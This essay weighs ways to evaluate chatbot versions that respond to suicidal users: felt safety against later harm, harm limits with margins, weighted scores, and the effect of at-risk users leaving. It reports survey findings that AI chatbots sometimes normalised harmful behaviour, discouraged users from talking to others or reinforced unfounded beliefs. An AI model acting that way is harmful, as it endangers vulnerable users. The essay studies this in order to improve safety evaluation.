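The same survey asked people to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking of suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues turned the rankings into a score from −3 to 3, where positive scores favoured crisis resources or a handover to a person, and negative scores favoured replies that continue the conversation. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, those with such thoughts 0.54, and those with at least two markers of risk 0.07. The group at highest risk therefore had, on average, almost no preference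 for the responses meant to protect them. They may know from experience what those responses are like, or their distress may be affecting their judgement, but the survey doesn't show which.

The second possibility is the main objection to this view. Many people who otherwise reject paternalism accept what philosophers call soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a person's choice isn't substantially voluntary. A choice made in the worst hour of a crisis may not be substantially voluntary. Users also can't observe what would have happened without the conversation, so they are the authority on how safe they felt but not necessarily on whether the conversation helped.

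One reply is to judge people's choices by their own values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own values from those that are mistaken only by somebody else's. A man who wants to see his daughter grow up, but refuses all help tonight, may be going against his own values. He could write an advance directive stating how he wants to be treated in a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) suggests something similar for chatbots. The man could name a friend the chatbot should suggest he contact, and say what it should do if he refuses. This would help people who have repeated crises more than those in their first, who are unlikely to have written anything down.

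The argument from autonomy is also much stronger against some measures than others. Sending the police interferes with a person, but a user can ignore a direct question about suicide or an honest disagreement, or log off. Asking or disagreeing is therefore hardly paternalistic, and a company can't defend removing the question by appealing to users' right to choose.

### Setting a limit on harm first

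A third approach rules out any version that exceeds a limit on serious harm, then ranks the rest by felt safety. It is appealing because no amount of extra comfort can make up for a death that the company could have prevented. Users' experience still affects the decision, and a company that sets the limit in advance can't quietly relax it when a popular version exceeds it.

However, any limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the limit is 200 harms per 10,000 users, a version with 199 passes and one with 201 fails, although they are almost equally harmful. Worse, a pleasant version with 199 harms would rank above a less pleasant one with 100.

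The evaluator can answer this objection by also setting a margin, as researchers do when they test whether a cheaper drug is almost as good as the standard one. Felt safety then decides only between versions whose rates of harm differ by less than the margin. With a margin of five per 10,000, the evaluator would choose the version with 100 harms. With this change, the approach seems the most defensible of the four for serious harms, though someone still has to choose both numbers.

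Intrusive safeguards need a separate test, because a version might meet the limit only by calling the police on thousands of people. Pope sets out seven conditions for overriding even a voluntary choice, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, and no morally preferable alternative that restricts the person less. One alternative to try is having the chatbot suggest contacting a friend, relative or peer. In Varadarajan and colleagues' study, people whose chatbots did this had higher odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00), while suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional (1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). These correlations rely on participants' memories, so a trial would have to test whether the suggestion made the difference.

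### Combining both in one score

An evaluator could instead assign points to each harm and each good experience and choose the version with the best total. Supporters can argue that everyone makes such trade-offs and that a score makes them visible. For example, a company that doesn't phone every user every night has accepted some risk to protect privacy and save money, even if it never says so.

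House sees no plausible way to combine outcomes as different as repeated self-harm, mood, quality of life and social participation. Researchers sometimes combine suicidal thinking, self-harm and suicide, which are closely related, but even those results are hard to interpret. Adding felt safety would be even harder. If each serious harm subtracts 100 points and each user who feels safe adds one, a version of the AI that caused ten more serious harms could get the same score by making 1,000 more users feel safe.

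A defender of scoring can respond by publishing the exchange rate between users' experience and harm, and showing how far it would have to move before a different version scored higher. People don't need to agree on the exact rate if the same version scores highest at every rate that reasonable people would accept. If the highest-scoring version changes within that range, scoring hasn't settled which version is better, but people can see that their disagreement is about the rate.

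### When a protective version drives users away

All four approaches need an estimate of harm. A version that users dislike can protect only those who keep using it. In an invented example, 10,000 people use a chatbot, and 200 of them would come to serious harm without help. Version A keeps everyone and prevents 5% of the harms, leaving 190. Version B asks harder questions and prevents 20% of the harms among those who stay, but some people leave.

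Let q be the share of the 200 who leave version B, and r the proportional rise in their risk because they left. The harms with version B are then

160 × (1 − q) + 200 × (1 + r) × q

The first part, 160, is the number of harms if everyone stays, since version B prevents 20% of 200. The second part is the additional harm when people leave. If leaving has no effect on risk, r is 0 and the total is 160 + 40q, which is below version A's 190 as long as q is less than 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If leaving raises risk by a fifth, r is 0.2 and the total is 160 + 80q, so version B does better only if q is less than 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

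| Share of the 200 who leave B | Harms with A | Harms with B if leaving has no effect | Harms with B if leaving raises risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 | 160 | 160 |
| 20% | 190 | 168 | 176 |
| 37.5% | 190 | 175 | 190 |
| 50% | 190 | 180 | 200 |
| 75% | 190 | 190 | 220 |

More generally, if version A prevents a share a of the harms and version B a share b among those who stay, version B does better when

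q < (b − a) ÷ (b + r)

The evaluator can find the break-even point without knowing how many people are at risk, because that number cancels out. Leaving can also lower risk, for example if an annoyed user rings her sister instead. If leaving lowers risk by 5% or more, people who leave do at least as well as they would have with version A, and version B is better however many leave.

The comparison depends on the share of at-risk users who leave, which can differ greatly from the share of all users who leave. Suppose only 2,000 of the 10,000 users leave version B, but they include 100 of the 200 at risk. If leaving raises risk by a fifth, 80 harms occur among those who stay and 120 among those who leave. The total of 200 is worse than version A's and no better than if nobody had received help, even though four users in five stayed.

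Testers can't learn which users would leave a conversation if their scripted users always stay. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested whether chatbots kept recommending outside help through as many as ten refusals. This is a useful measure of persistence, but a real user may close the window after the second refusal.

Comparing people who left with people who stayed is also a poor way to estimate r, because those who left may have been at higher risk from the start. An evaluator who runs a randomised trial and follows up everyone, including those who left, doesn't need to know r. If such a trial isn't possible, the evaluator can ask people who left what they did next, and calculate the result for a range of plausible values of r. Estimating a and b separately would also require a group with no chatbot.

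### Two verdicts on the same figures

Suppose a fifth of the people at risk leave version B, and leaving raises their risk by a fifth. There are then 190 harms with version A and 176 with version B. The evaluator also asks everyone, including people who left, whether they felt safe, and 9,000 say yes with version A and 7,000 with version B.

An evaluator who decides by later outcomes chooses version B, which has 14 fewer harms. A second evaluator had set a limit of 200 harms, the number expected with no help. Both versions meet that limit, so this evaluator chooses version A because 2,000 more people felt safe. The two evaluators accept the same figures. If the second had set the limit at 180, or added a margin of five harms, both would have chosen version B.

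Treating users as the authority also favours version A. With a weighted score, the result depends on whether one serious harm counts for more than about 143 people feeling safe (2,000 ÷ 14). Most people would probably say it does if the harms are deaths and life-threatening injuries, but they might not if "serious harm" includes a cancelled therapy appointment. The evaluator has to define "serious harm" before anyone can sensibly choose a weight or a limit.

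### A procedure for deciding

The evaluator should define serious harm, name the main outcome, and set the limit and margin before seeing any results. The company shouldn't do this alone. Tyler, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a core outcome set for interventions to improve discharge*, chose outcomes for research on people leaving psychiatric hospital by consulting service users, families and carers, professionals, researchers and policymakers. They used a survey, two rounds of rating and a final meeting. A similar panel could set limits for a chatbot. It should set separate limits for serious harm, for particular failures such as encouraging self-harm, and for users who felt threatened or coerced. The third limit stops a company from meeting its safety target by frightening people.

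Next, the evaluator should compare the limit with the whole range of plausible results, not just the best estimate. If the 190 and 176 harms came from a trial with 10,000 people in each version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51 fewer harms with version B to 23 more. By the earlier formula for trial size, reliably detecting a difference of 14 harms per 10,000 people would take about 144,000 people per version. With only the smaller trial, the evaluator can't say that version B is safer, or that the two are close enough for felt safety to decide. A response audit that finds no failures doesn't settle the question either, because rare failures may not appear in even a few thousand test conversations.

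The limits must also hold for the people most at risk, because an average can hide harm to them. Suppose a new version reduces harms from 160 to 120 among 9,500 lower-risk users but raises them from 40 to 60 among 500 users with recent suicidal thoughts. Total harms fall from 200 to 180, even though harms in the smaller group rise by half.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54.0% of respondents said that an AI had at least once normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 44.1% among those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 people who reported a psychiatric hospital stay. The survey can't establish whether the chatbots behaved differently with these groups or the groups had different conversations with them.

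Satisfaction can differ between groups. *Help-seeker expectations and outcomes of a crisis support service* (2022) found that people who contacted an Australian crisis service about suicide expected more from it than others did and were less likely to say it had met their expectations. The evaluator should choose a few such groups to compare in advance.

After comparing the groups, the evaluator should look closely at people who felt safe but came to harm and people who felt unsafe but did well. With users' consent, clinicians can read these conversations mixed in with others, without knowing how each person fared. Clinicians who know that a conversation ended badly will tend to see warning signs in it. If the same feature, such as a promise to keep everything confidential, keeps appearing in the conversations of people who felt safe but came to harm, the company can change it and run a new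 comparison. A few striking cases shouldn't overturn a trial's result, but they can suggest what to test next.

A company will often have to decide whether to release a new version without outcome data, but it can still act on the evidence it has.

| What the evaluator knows | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Testers found more serious failures than the limit allows | Don't release it, however well users rate it |
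| It passed the audit, and users feel safer | Release it to a random share of consenting users, follow them up, and don't claim that it reduces harm |
| It passed the audit, but users feel less safe | Find out which moments felt unsafe and who left, then test a gentler way of doing the same thing |
| Ratings are good overall, but users with suicidal thoughts report more harm | Keep those users on the existing version if it is safer for them, and investigate before any wider release |

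Felt safety counts for more here than it would with full data, because it is one of the few things the evaluator can measure. The evaluator should write down when the first outcome data are due and which result would reverse the decision, so that a temporary decision doesn't become permanent. If the date passes without data, the company should stop expanding the release until the data arrive.
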